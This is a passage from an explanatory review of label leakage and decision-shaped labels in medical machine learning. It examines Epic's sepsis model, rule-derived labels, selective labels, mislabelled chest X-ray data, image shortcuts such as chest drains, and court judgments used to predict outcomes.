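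The AUROC also depended on which order set the cut-off. It was 0.53 when the cut-off was the blood culture alone, but stayed at 0.61 when it was intravenous fluids. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order blood cultures when their suspicion is strong. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

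Another possible explanation for the fall in AUROC is that an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data and a more distant event to predict, which would lower any model's performance. At the first sign of treatment, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and drug orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The team therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

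That is a loss of 0.09, against 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the fall also occurred in a model that did not use orders. The extra 0.06 is consistent with dependence on clinicians' suspicion, but the split is rough. The two models differ in other ways, and the comparison model may also reflect some judgement, because nurses may take vital signs more often when they are worried. The word "may" is therefore warranted in the headline of the University of Michigan's own news story, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

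The method may also have put the Epic model at a disadvantage. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. Since the team used each patient's highest score, patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high one, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

A proxy for recognition can fall before or after the moment a clinician first suspects sepsis. Of the lactate orders, 38% came from order sets, which are preset bundles of orders, and some of those may have been routine. A routine order puts the cut-off too early, which makes the test too harsh. The cut-off can also be too late, because a doctor may have been worried for an hour before ordering anything. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions of eight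 real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. Scores from before a patient meets the criteria are therefore a poor substitute for scores from before recognition.

Epic told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. The model could help patients even if its AUROC before treatment is poor, since an alert might prompt staff to finish what a colleague had started. But the low score before the criteria were met was not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools three studies of the model for a combined AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

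Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted decision trees and which each hospital can tune to its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They too moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the earliest order for an antibiotic, a lactate measurement or a body fluid culture, where one came first. This time the scores hardly changed:

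| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The lead times are for correctly flagged patients, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and at which between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These results are good evidence that some hospital models do more than repeat what doctors already suspect. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as inputs among the first version's probable weaknesses, and say that the second version addressed such concerns.

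Still, the jump from 0.47 to 0.80 at Michigan overstates the improvement. Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, many of them short, and healthy people who soon go home are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. They also used a different definition of sepsis. On their data, even the first version reached 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 in the earlier study. The second version outperformed the first on the same patients, including before clinicians' first orders, so some of the improvement is real.

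The second version was also sending alerts to staff during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the data would show the model ahead of the doctor, even if she had been about to order one anyway. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the model, so the alerts probably had little effect on who counted as a case, but they could still have affected the lead times.

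Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by studying the second version at three Boston-area hospitals while its scores were hidden from staff. They used it without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the hourly assessment, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

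They argue that the per-patient figure is flattering because it uses a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when individual scores were used to predict sepsis within four hours. But they compared the model with clinicians only per patient, and Tuttle and colleagues made no such comparison. So neither study shows how well the new model's individual scores rank patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

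### Uses that can accept a clinician's judgement

Defenders of these inputs can accept most of the argument and still hold that, for many purposes, a prediction is useful even after doctors suspect the outcome. A manager who needs to know how many intensive care beds the hospital will need tomorrow can use a model that gathers the doctors' judgements from their orders, which saves her from asking them. It doesn't matter to her whether they already know which patients are deteriorating. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models of this kind for staffing, planning and resource allocation. The emergency department at NYU Langone had a similar aim when it used drug orders to predict which patients would need a bed.

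A prediction can also help the doctor who ordered the test, for example if she suspects sepsis in ten patients and wants to know which to see first. An alert that comes after the first test but before the first antibiotic could still speed up treatment. The first Epic model offered little of this benefit. Its AUROC was only 0.55 with the cut-off at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, which let it use earlier test orders.

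Statisticians use the term *informative presence* when the existence of a value in a patient's record is itself information about the patient. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in class 4 of anaesthetists' standard scale, who have life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

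Agniel and colleagues recommend deliberately modelling such patterns rather than treating them as noise. Insurance claims, for example, often show that a patient had a test but not what it found. A researcher could guess which results were abnormal from how soon the doctor repeated the test. A test at 4 a.m. also reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which may not appear elsewhere in the record.

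Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, agree that indicators of whether a value is missing are the most informative for prediction. But they warn that a model can become brittle if it doesn't properly account for why values are missing. Their example is troponin, which doctors usually measure only when they think a heart attack is likely. A model that doesn't account for this would predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that measures troponin more routinely.

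That error is large in the worked example if the hospital starts testing every patient on admission. All 1,000 patients then have an order, so the model gives those with the sign an 84% chance of being sick and the rest a 47% chance. It predicts about 560 sick patients, although there are still 100. Before anyone had ordered a test, the same model predicted about 25. Even a manager who is happy to use doctors' judgements needs a new model when the ordering policy changes.

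Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related problem. A doctor orders a test to rule out a dangerous condition, and the normal result reassures her. But a model that has learned from orders may still give the patient a high risk score because the test was ordered. If she takes the score seriously and orders more tests, those orders could raise it further.

### Matching the input to the purpose

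*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) also treats leakage as depending on how the model will be used. It argues that the common "no time machine" rule against using information from the future is not enough, and proposes that designers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. In the ordinary sense of those words, cadence is when and how often the model gives its output, perspective is whose view of the case it takes, and applicability is which patients and decisions it is for. A score at 06:00 for every patient on the ward differs in all three from one that a doctor requests at 07:30 for a patient she already suspects has an infection.

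Under the framework, label leakage can be "appropriate" or inappropriate. Kaufman and colleagues define leaked information as illegitimate, so under their definition appropriate leakage is a contradiction. In practice, the two approaches could lead to the same conclusion about the blood culture order.

Yang and colleagues separate four problems that researchers easily run together. Their article is a viewpoint without new data, but the distinction is useful because each problem needs a different remedy:

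| Problem | Example | Breaks the time rule? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | A discharge code | Yes | Use only what was visible at the prediction time |
| A clinician's judgement enters the inputs | An unplanned lactate test | No | Test the model before recognition proxies, and trace where its inputs came from |
| A clinician's judgement enters the target | The time of the first antibiotic as the time of onset | No | State what the target means and who determines it |
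| Treatment changes the outcome | Death after early antibiotics | No | State that the prediction assumes current care, or use methods for causal questions |

The culture order at 07:20 belongs in the second row. Deleting all the orders would not fully solve the problem in that row, because a worried doctor may also ask for more frequent blood pressure readings. Each reading measures the patient, but the number of readings reflects the doctor's worry.

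Ghassemi and colleagues give a well-known example of treatment changing the outcome. In one hospital dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A model could learn that asthma protects against death. The patients' asthma was recorded in time and the deaths were real, so checking dates or removing test orders would not reveal the mistake.

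The third row concerns the target itself. If a hospital dates the start of an infection from the first dose of antibiotics, a model trained on that date learns to predict when doctors start treatment, even if its only inputs are temperature and pulse.

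## Labels produced by the decision process

Dating an infection from the first antibiotic is only one way for a label to go wrong. There are four main ways, and each has its own test:

| Origin of the label | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A rule computes it from the inputs | A sepsis label based on blood values that the model also receives | Apply the rule to the inputs and compare the result with the label |
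| It records a decision, not a condition | A billing code for stroke | Among people who certainly had a stroke, check whether the inputs predict who has the code |
| It exists only for people someone chose to examine | The result of a heart test | Look for later signs of disease in people nobody tested |
| It belongs to another episode | A pneumonia code from last year's admission, attached to today's X-ray | Trace each label to its source record and compare the dates |

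### Labels that a rule computes from the inputs

Experts have agreed to define many diseases by measurements and thresholds. The Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with organ damage. Doctors grade the damage with the SOFA score, which gives points for each of six organ systems, and a total of two points normally meets the requirement. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. A bilirubin level up to 1.2 mg per decilitre gets no points, up to 1.9 gets one, up to 5.9 gets two, up to 11.9 gets three, and anything higher gets four.

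A program can apply a rule-based definition of a disease, such as Sepsis-3 for sepsis, to thousands of records, which is much cheaper than having doctors judge each patient. In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler cite an overview of 22 studies on predicting sepsis, all but one of which took their labels from rules of this kind.

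Hagmann and colleagues object to giving a model the same measurements that the rule uses, which they call *defining features*. Suppose a model predicts the liver score and has bilirubin among its inputs. Nothing can predict this label better than the rule's list of thresholds, so training pushes the model towards that list, and it learns nothing from the other inputs because they can't improve the fit. The model scores almost perfectly on test data labelled by the same rule, but it only repeats what a doctor could have looked up, and it fails for patients with no bilirubin measurement.

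A strong correlation with the label doesn't identify a defining feature, because a real risk factor can also correlate strongly. Their detection procedure therefore uses a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts the label from a sum of curves, one for each input:

g(E[*y* | *x*]) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here E[*y* | *x*] is the expected label for a patient with inputs *x*, and g is a fixed transformation, such as the log-odds for a yes-or-no label. Each curve *f* shows how the prediction changes with one input, and a curve that is flat at zero means that the input contributes nothing. The procedure has two steps:

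1. Choose candidate inputs, for example those that correlate most strongly with the label, and fit GAMs to different combinations of them. Measure each model's fit on a scale from 0%, for always predicting the average, to 100%, for reproducing every label. Among the models that fit almost perfectly, take the simplest.
2. Add the remaining candidates to that model. If their curves go flat, the inputs from step 1 are defining features.

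When an input predicts the label strongly but does not fully determine it, other inputs can still improve the prediction. Hagmann and colleagues argue from a known property of GAMs that, if the model can represent the labelling rule, the curves of all inputs outside the rule shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

They tried the procedure on about 404,000 measurement points from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany:

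| Label | Defining features found | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and daily urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

For the liver score, the steps in the bilirubin curve fell exactly at the official thresholds. The fit was worse for the kidney score because that score is the higher of two sub-scores, and a sum of curves can't fully represent a maximum.

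For sepsis, the procedure found that the SOFA score contributed nothing, even though organ damage is half of the Sepsis-3 definition. In this unit, only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below two, so an infection alone implied the sepsis label 98% of the time. The usual evidence for a suspected infection is the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture, both of which are decision traces. On a ward where nearly every infected patient has organ damage, a label built this way shows little more than whether doctors suspected an infection.

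The result also shows that the procedure can miss an input that is part of the definition. The procedure doesn't show why an input reproduces the label, so a discharge code that had leaked into the inputs could pass both steps, as bilirubin did.

The procedure also works on a trained model whose training data are unavailable, using the model's predictions in place of the labels. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network that predicted the liver score from 43 inputs with 97% accuracy. A GAM with bilirubin alone reproduced 99% of the variation in the network's predictions. When they replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted a score of zero for 99.7% of the test data, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of zeros in the data.

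They take this as evidence that the network had failed to learn other signs of liver trouble. But a second network, trained without bilirubin, also reached only 76% accuracy. The other 42 inputs seem to have contained little information that could improve accuracy, so including bilirubin may not have caused the first network to miss anything useful.

In all of these experiments, the inputs and the label came from the same moment. An early-warning model has a harder task, because today's bilirubin doesn't determine tomorrow's. Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to persist, since measurements change slowly and researchers often fill gaps by carrying the last value forward, but they did not test this. If 90% of patients keep the same liver score overnight, a model that copies today's score is right 90% of the time, so a forecasting model has to beat that baseline to show that it can predict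 changes.

### Autism questionnaires and kidney tests

In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) audited two public autism-screening datasets on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers and the other 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults. Each row contains the answers to ten questions, the total score, a few facts such as age and sex, and a label for autistic traits.

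For toddlers, the label is positive exactly when the score is above 3. In the older group, nobody with a score below 6 has a positive label, but only 1,804 of the 2,880 people with a score of 6 or more do. Ben Ammar and Karamti conclude that the rule is only approximate for this group, but more likely they tested the wrong cut-off. Their models separated the two classes perfectly when given the score, which would be very hard if the score did not determine the label. A true cut-off of 7 would produce this pattern.

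They then trained models on both datasets together with three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total score, answers and personal facts | 1.00 |
| Answers and personal facts | 0.95 |
| Personal facts only | 0.77 |

The fall to 0.95 is odd, because the answers determine the score, and the audit doesn't explain it. The 0.77 is also too high, as Ben Ammar and Karamti themselves show. About 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group, so a model can gain accuracy by using age to tell which dataset a person came from. Within each group alone, the AUROC was 0.62 for toddlers and 0.73 for the older group. In the combined data without any information on age, it was 0.54.

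None of these figures measures how well a model detects autism, because the label is the outcome of a questionnaire, not a clinician's diagnosis. Removing the answers from the inputs doesn't solve that problem, and it discards the most useful information a screening tool could have. A better test keeps the answers and uses a clinician's diagnosis as the label. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a 2025 study by Sollis, Wall and Washington, which found that small sets of the toddler questions still predicted clinicians' diagnoses.

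Research on chronic kidney disease raises the same concern across many studies. Doctors diagnose the disease mainly from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 studies, 122 of which (72%) classified disease already present when the measurements were taken. Many of these used laboratory values that help define the disease, and several reported accuracies at or near 100%. Sixty of the 169 used the same public dataset of 400 cases, so their high scores aren't independent evidence.

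The review doesn't claim that every such study has a leak, and it doesn't count how many used features that define the diagnosis. A formal diagnosis also requires the abnormality to last at least three months, so one creatinine value isn't enough for one. A program that sorts patients by their laboratory values can be useful, but it doesn't provide the early prediction of kidney disease that many of these studies appear to promise.

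### Labels that record a decision

A stroke appears in hospital billing data only if the patient seeks help, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, someone recognises the damage on the scan, and a coder enters the code. The code is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the condition of interest.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure neither the inputs nor the outcome perfectly, and that algorithms can therefore reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Basic probability shows how. For people with inputs *x*,

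P(recorded | *x*) = P(stroke | *x*) × P(recorded | stroke, *x*) + P(no stroke | *x*) × P(recorded | no stroke, *x*).

The first product covers recorded strokes, and the second covers false records, such as a code for a suspected stroke that a scan later ruled out. A model trained on the codes learns the left side, so it can improve its predictions by learning whose strokes doctors record as well as who has strokes.

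In a made-up example, 1,000 people see a doctor regularly and 1,000 seldom do. The data contain 90% of the strokes in the first group and 30% of those in the second. A model's only input is whether someone had a routine check-up last year, which identifies the regular visitors. The model gives them the higher risk in each of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Recorded strokes, regular visitors | Recorded strokes, others | AUROC for codes | AUROC for strokes |
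|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each group have a stroke | 9% | 3% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The same, but 2% of healthy regular visitors get a false code | 10.8% | 3% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 10% of regular visitors and 15% of the others have a stroke | 9% | 4.5% | 0.59 | 0.44 |

In the first scenario, having a check-up doesn't predict the risk of stroke, and all of the model's advantage over chance comes from the recording term. In the last scenario, the model ranks the safer group as higher risk and still appears to do better than chance. Testing it on new people wouldn't reveal the mistake, because their codes come from the same process. If the hospital then used the scores to decide whom to scan, it would find even more of the regular visitors' strokes, and the next model would learn a wider gap between the groups.

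An incomplete label isn't always this harmful. If every stroke had the same 50% chance of being recorded and there were no false codes, the model would learn half the true risk for each person and still rank people correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the chance of being recorded varies with the model's inputs, or with something the inputs predict.

Measuring that variation requires finding strokes that doctors missed. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, inferred them afterwards, which is often possible with strokes. In Florida's emergency departments, doctors missed strokes in Black patients about twice as often as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained on the original diagnoses would therefore tend to underestimate Black patients' risk. It could do so even without race as an input, if neighbourhood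 or insurance revealed a patient's race.

Spending on care can mislead in the same way when it is used to measure the need for care. Insurers have precise records of what they paid, but the amount depends on how ill people are and on how much care they get for a given illness. Suppose two women are equally ill, but the first can't easily take time off work to see a doctor. Her care costs $5,000 a year, and the second woman's costs $9,000. A programme that offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000 will leave out the first woman, even if the model predicts both costs exactly.

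A well-known American system had this fault. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool meant to find patients with high needs but trained on past insurance claims. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) reports that models used to refer millions of patients to care-management programmes excluded Black patients whose health was similar to that of white patients. The same prediction could suit an insurer setting next year's budget, because cost would then be the right target.

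Doctors' readings are another proxy. In lecture slides, Obermeyer (2023) argues that medical machine learning has adopted human labels wholesale, for example in detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs, and that such models learn to automate human judgement. He would rather train them on test results. To predict heart disease, he uses blockages found by cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and he calls this a good but imperfect proxy for the truth. These labels depend less on doctors' opinions, but a doctor still decides who gets the test.

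### Labels that exist only for people someone examined

*Selective labels* arise when earlier decisions determine which cases have a label. In Obermeyer's work on heart attacks, 98–99% of cases had no test result. A researcher can train a model on the remaining 1–2%, but these are the patients doctors thought worth testing.

In a hypothetical emergency department, doctors test many patients with chest pain but test patients without it only if they look gravely ill. Nobody records how a patient looks.

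| | No chest pain | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tested patients | 50 | 200 |
| Tested patients with a blockage | 20 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| All patients with a blockage | 90 (1%) | 50 (5%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that chest pain halves the risk. On held-out tested patients, its probabilities are exactly right and its AUROC is 0.59. If the hospital uses it on everyone, it ranks patients worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37, and assigns a 40% risk to 9,000 people whose true risk is 1%.

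Held-out accuracy can't reveal this, because the held-out patients went through the same selection. If 500 of the 8,950 untested patients without chest pain had a blockage, instead of 70, every number the researcher can calculate from the test results would stay the same. From those results alone, the true rate among patients without chest pain could be anything from 0.2%, if all the untested patients are healthy, to 99.7%, if all are sick.

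If doctors chose whom to test using only information the model also has, tested and untested patients with the same inputs would have the same risk. The test results would then be a fair guide to the risk of untested patients, as long as doctors tested some patients of every kind. The example fails the first condition because doctors also used how ill people looked, which was not among the model's inputs.

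Counting every untested patient as healthy replaces the missing labels with a proxy label. In the example, the model would then learn a risk of 0.2% for patients without chest pain and 4% for those with it. It now ranks the two groups correctly, but it understates the risk by a factor of more than four for the patients doctors seldom test, who would also benefit most from a warning.

Obermeyer suggests two ways to learn about untested patients. One is to look for signs of missed heart attacks in their later records, and the other is to use variation in testing that is as good as random. For the second, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) uses differences between shifts, since some groups of staff test more than others.

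Suppose, for example, that two shifts each receive 1,000 similar patients. The more cautious shift tests 40 and finds 9 blockages, while the other tests 20 and finds 6. The 20 extra tests found 3 extra blockages, so about 15% of the patients whom only the cautious shift would test have a blockage, half the 30% rate among those the other shift tests. The method works only if the shifts don't differ in other ways that affect the results, and it can't estimate the rate among patients whom no shift would test.

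Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested some patients too much and others too little. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If so, a model trained on the tested patients has the fewest labels for the patients doctors overlook.

### Labels attached to the wrong episode

A label can correctly record a disease but refer to a different illness from the one the inputs describe. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a published dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC databases. Each X-ray comes from a separate admission and has labels for eight conditions, including pneumonia, fracture and lung cancer.

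In all 6,074 patients with more than one X-ray, the eight labels never changed from one X-ray to the next, even when years had passed between them. That is implausible for pneumonia, from which people recover. Bui and colleagues looked for a rule that would reproduce the labels from the hospital's diagnostic codes, and found one that worked for 10,477 of the 10,479 patients. The rule takes the last admission listed for the patient in the file, searches the titles of its codes for a keyword, and copies the result to all the patient's X-rays. The file was not in date order, so the last admission listed was not necessarily the most recent.

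As a result, only 36% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, while 32% had labels from an earlier admission and 32% from a later one. When Bui and colleagues applied the same rule to each X-ray's own admission, at least one label changed for 10,707 X-rays (37%). A third of the X-rays labelled positive for pneumonia came from admissions without a pneumonia code.

The dataset also included eleven facts about each patient, such as age, heart rate and smoking, which were also the same for all of a patient's X-rays. Only 152 combinations of these facts belonged to more than one patient, so they were usually enough to identify the patient. If a patient's X-rays were in both the training and the test data, a model could use these facts to match them and reproduce the labels from training.

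Bui and colleagues measured the effect with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sick patients found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, giving more weight to the first. These are averages over the eight conditions for models that used only the eleven facts:

| Labels | Patients | F2 of the models | F2 if every prediction is "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
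| Copied from one admission | Same patients in training and test data | 0.791 | 0.282 |
| Copied from one admission | Separate patients | 0.280 | 0.282 |
| From the X-ray's own admission | Same patients in training and test data | 0.421 | 0.291 |
| From the X-ray's own admission | Separate patients | 0.294 | 0.291 |

A lookup table that copied the labels of a training X-ray with the same eleven facts scored 0.788 in the first setting, almost as high as the trained models. Correcting the labels removed most of the models' advantage over always predicting "positive", even when the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. Most of the remaining advantage came from conditions that persist from one admission to the next, such as scoliosis (a curved spine).

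Besides the problem with the dates, the keywords used for the labels also matched codes for other conditions. The keyword for lung cancer matched a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, and only 14% of the patients with a positive label had a tumour that began in the lung or its airways. For tuberculosis, only 11% of the patients with a positive label had a diagnosis of the disease, and the rest had codes such as a reaction to a skin test. The most common match for "fracture" was osteoporosis *without* a current fracture.

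With labels from the right admission and separate patients, the best image model had an AUROC of 0.65 for the broad cancer label. When Bui and colleagues restricted the label to cancers that began in the lung or its airways, the AUROC rose to 0.82. The two figures are for different diseases, so the gain doesn't come only from cleaner labels. The part of the model that processes the images had already been trained on 97% of these X-rays, though without the diagnoses. The corrected labels still come from billing codes, which no clinician checked against the patients.

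### Leakage, measurement error or the wrong target

Researchers use the word "leakage" for several of these faults. Ben Ammar and Karamti call the autism label a clear case, because the answers determine the label. Hagmann and colleagues don't use the word for defining features, which they regard as legitimate inputs, and their view fits better with a definition based on intended use. A program that scores a questionnaire can legitimately use the answers, but its developers would be wrong to claim that it diagnoses autism.

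That mistake is a failure of *construct validity*, which is how well a measured quantity represents the concept that people care about. Using cost to represent need is another example. With measurement error, the quantity is the right one but the record of it is sometimes wrong, as when a coder overlooks a stroke. Selective labels are a problem of missing data.

The chest X-ray dataset had several faults. A pneumonia label from the wrong year is measurement error, and using "malignant neoplasm" to mean lung cancer is poor construct validity. Including the same patients in the training and test data is contamination. Target leakage, in the strict sense, occurred wherever the eleven facts included a blood count or heart rate that was measured after the X-ray and revealed the later diagnosis. Bui and colleagues think this is possible because the data preparation code did not restrict when these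 measurements were taken.

Calling a poor proxy label "leakage" also has a practical advantage, since reviewers already recognise the word as a warning. But poor proxy labels and leaking inputs behave differently once a model is in use. A leaking input usually makes the model's scores fall, which a hospital can notice if it monitors the model. A model trained on a poor proxy label, such as billing codes, can keep its score for years because it still predicts the codes well, so monitoring against those codes won't reveal the fault.

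Leaking inputs and labels produced by the decision process also need different remedies. Developers can remove a leaking input or rebuild it from an earlier version of the record. To make a model predict need instead of cost, they have to replace the labels, because changing the inputs doesn't change what the model is trained to predict. Deleting the questionnaire answers from the autism data, as if they were an ordinary leak, makes the model worse at screening and leaves the doubtful label in place.

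Kernahan and colleagues suggest that developers write down the ideal target before looking at the one in the data. This means specifying exactly what they want to predict and who or what should supply the labels, such as a specialist, a general practitioner or a laboratory test. They applied this check to ten recent papers on tools that use the text of health records. When the actual target fell short of the ideal, it was usually because developers had settled for the data they could get. The developers then justified continuing by pointing to other goals, and loose wording hid the tool's limits. For example, "predicts sepsis" sounds far more useful than "predicts when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria", but the labels may support only the second claim.

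## Images and texts shaped by someone who knew the answer

A developer can check a table for leakage by asking who filled in each column and when. An X-ray or a court judgment reaches a model as a grid of pixels or a sequence of words, with no columns to check, and a decision trace can be anywhere in it.

### Chest drains in X-rays

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. An X-ray taken after the drain is in may still be labelled positive for pneumothorax, but the visible drain shows that someone has already diagnosed and treated the condition. A model can then score well by recognising the drain.

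*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the collection's labels for 14 conditions come from radiologists' reports, not from a check of each image.

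The team took an existing neural network trained on these images, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

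If all three AUROC calculations had used the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The reported figure differs from this, so the calculations may have used different comparison groups.

Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 might remain even if the tubes were invisible, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and a large one may be easier to see.

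*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence that models use the drain itself. In two datasets, models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to X-rays with a drain, for both men and women, whether or not the X-rays were labeled as showing a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain the higher scores for patients who didn't have one, though some of the negative labels may be wrong. A cleaner test would be to edit only the drain out of an X-ray and measure how far the score fell.

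As with test orders, a model can fairly use the chest drain for some purposes, such as checking whether a treated lung has re-expanded, but not for finding unnoticed pneumothoraces.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar pattern in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The AUROC was 0.98 for images with surgical hardware, such as a metal plate, compared with 0.91 overall. But it is reasonable to call an X-ray abnormal because it shows hardware, so recognising hardware is part of the task.

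### Ink beside a mole

A doctor who plans to remove a suspicious mole may draw on the skin around it, and the ink appears in later photographs. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier experiment on a model that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. The model rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when the skin next to them was marked, which significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared.

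Like the blood culture order in the hip replacement example, the ink is already there when the model makes its prediction, but it reflects a doctor's suspicion. The result shows that ink can cause false alarms, but not whether the model would also miss an unmarked melanoma, which would be the more dangerous mistake.

Whether ink distorts a result also depends on which lesions the data includes. The melanoma study kept photographs with surgical markings, and its task was to tell invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of the skin. Every lesion needed removal, so ink could not separate suspicious lesions from harmless ones. The study acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors were more likely to outline thick melanomas.

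### The facts of a case, as the court wrote them

A person who looks for a tube or a pen mark in an image can see it, but in a text, the author's knowledge of the outcome may affect only the choice and wording of facts.

The best-known example is from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court publishes a judgment after it has decided the case. The judgment sets out the procedure, the circumstances of the case, the relevant domestic law, the legal arguments and finally the outcome.

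In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained models on 584 of these cases. The cases concerned torture and degrading treatment (Article 3), fair trials (Article 6), and private and family life (Article 8). For each article, the court had found a violation in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The team deleted the section that announces the outcome. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method, on the frequencies of common phrases of up to four words and on groups of related phrases that served as topics.

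The best models were right 79% of the time on average. Models given only the circumstances of the case were right 76% of the time, and models given only the section on the law were right 62% of the time. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. But the same result would appear if the judges had decided entirely on the law and the court had written the circumstances to suit its decision.

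Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the facts in a judgment can differ from what anyone knew beforehand. Each side answers and refines the other's account, and witnesses may change their evidence at the hearing. Where the parties disagree, the court decides what happened. The judgment then describes only the facts that matter under the rules the court considers relevant. This version of the facts doesn't exist before the hearing, so a lawyer advising a client at that stage can't give it to a model.

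Aletras and colleagues had raised the problem themselves. They acknowledged that the court's wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome", and said that they used judgments because they had no access to the original applications. They offered three reasons to think the distortion was limited:

- The court has little power to investigate facts and usually relies on the accounts of national courts that have already heard the case.
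- It can't openly show bias, so it has to describe the facts in neutral terms and is unlikely to omit crucial events.
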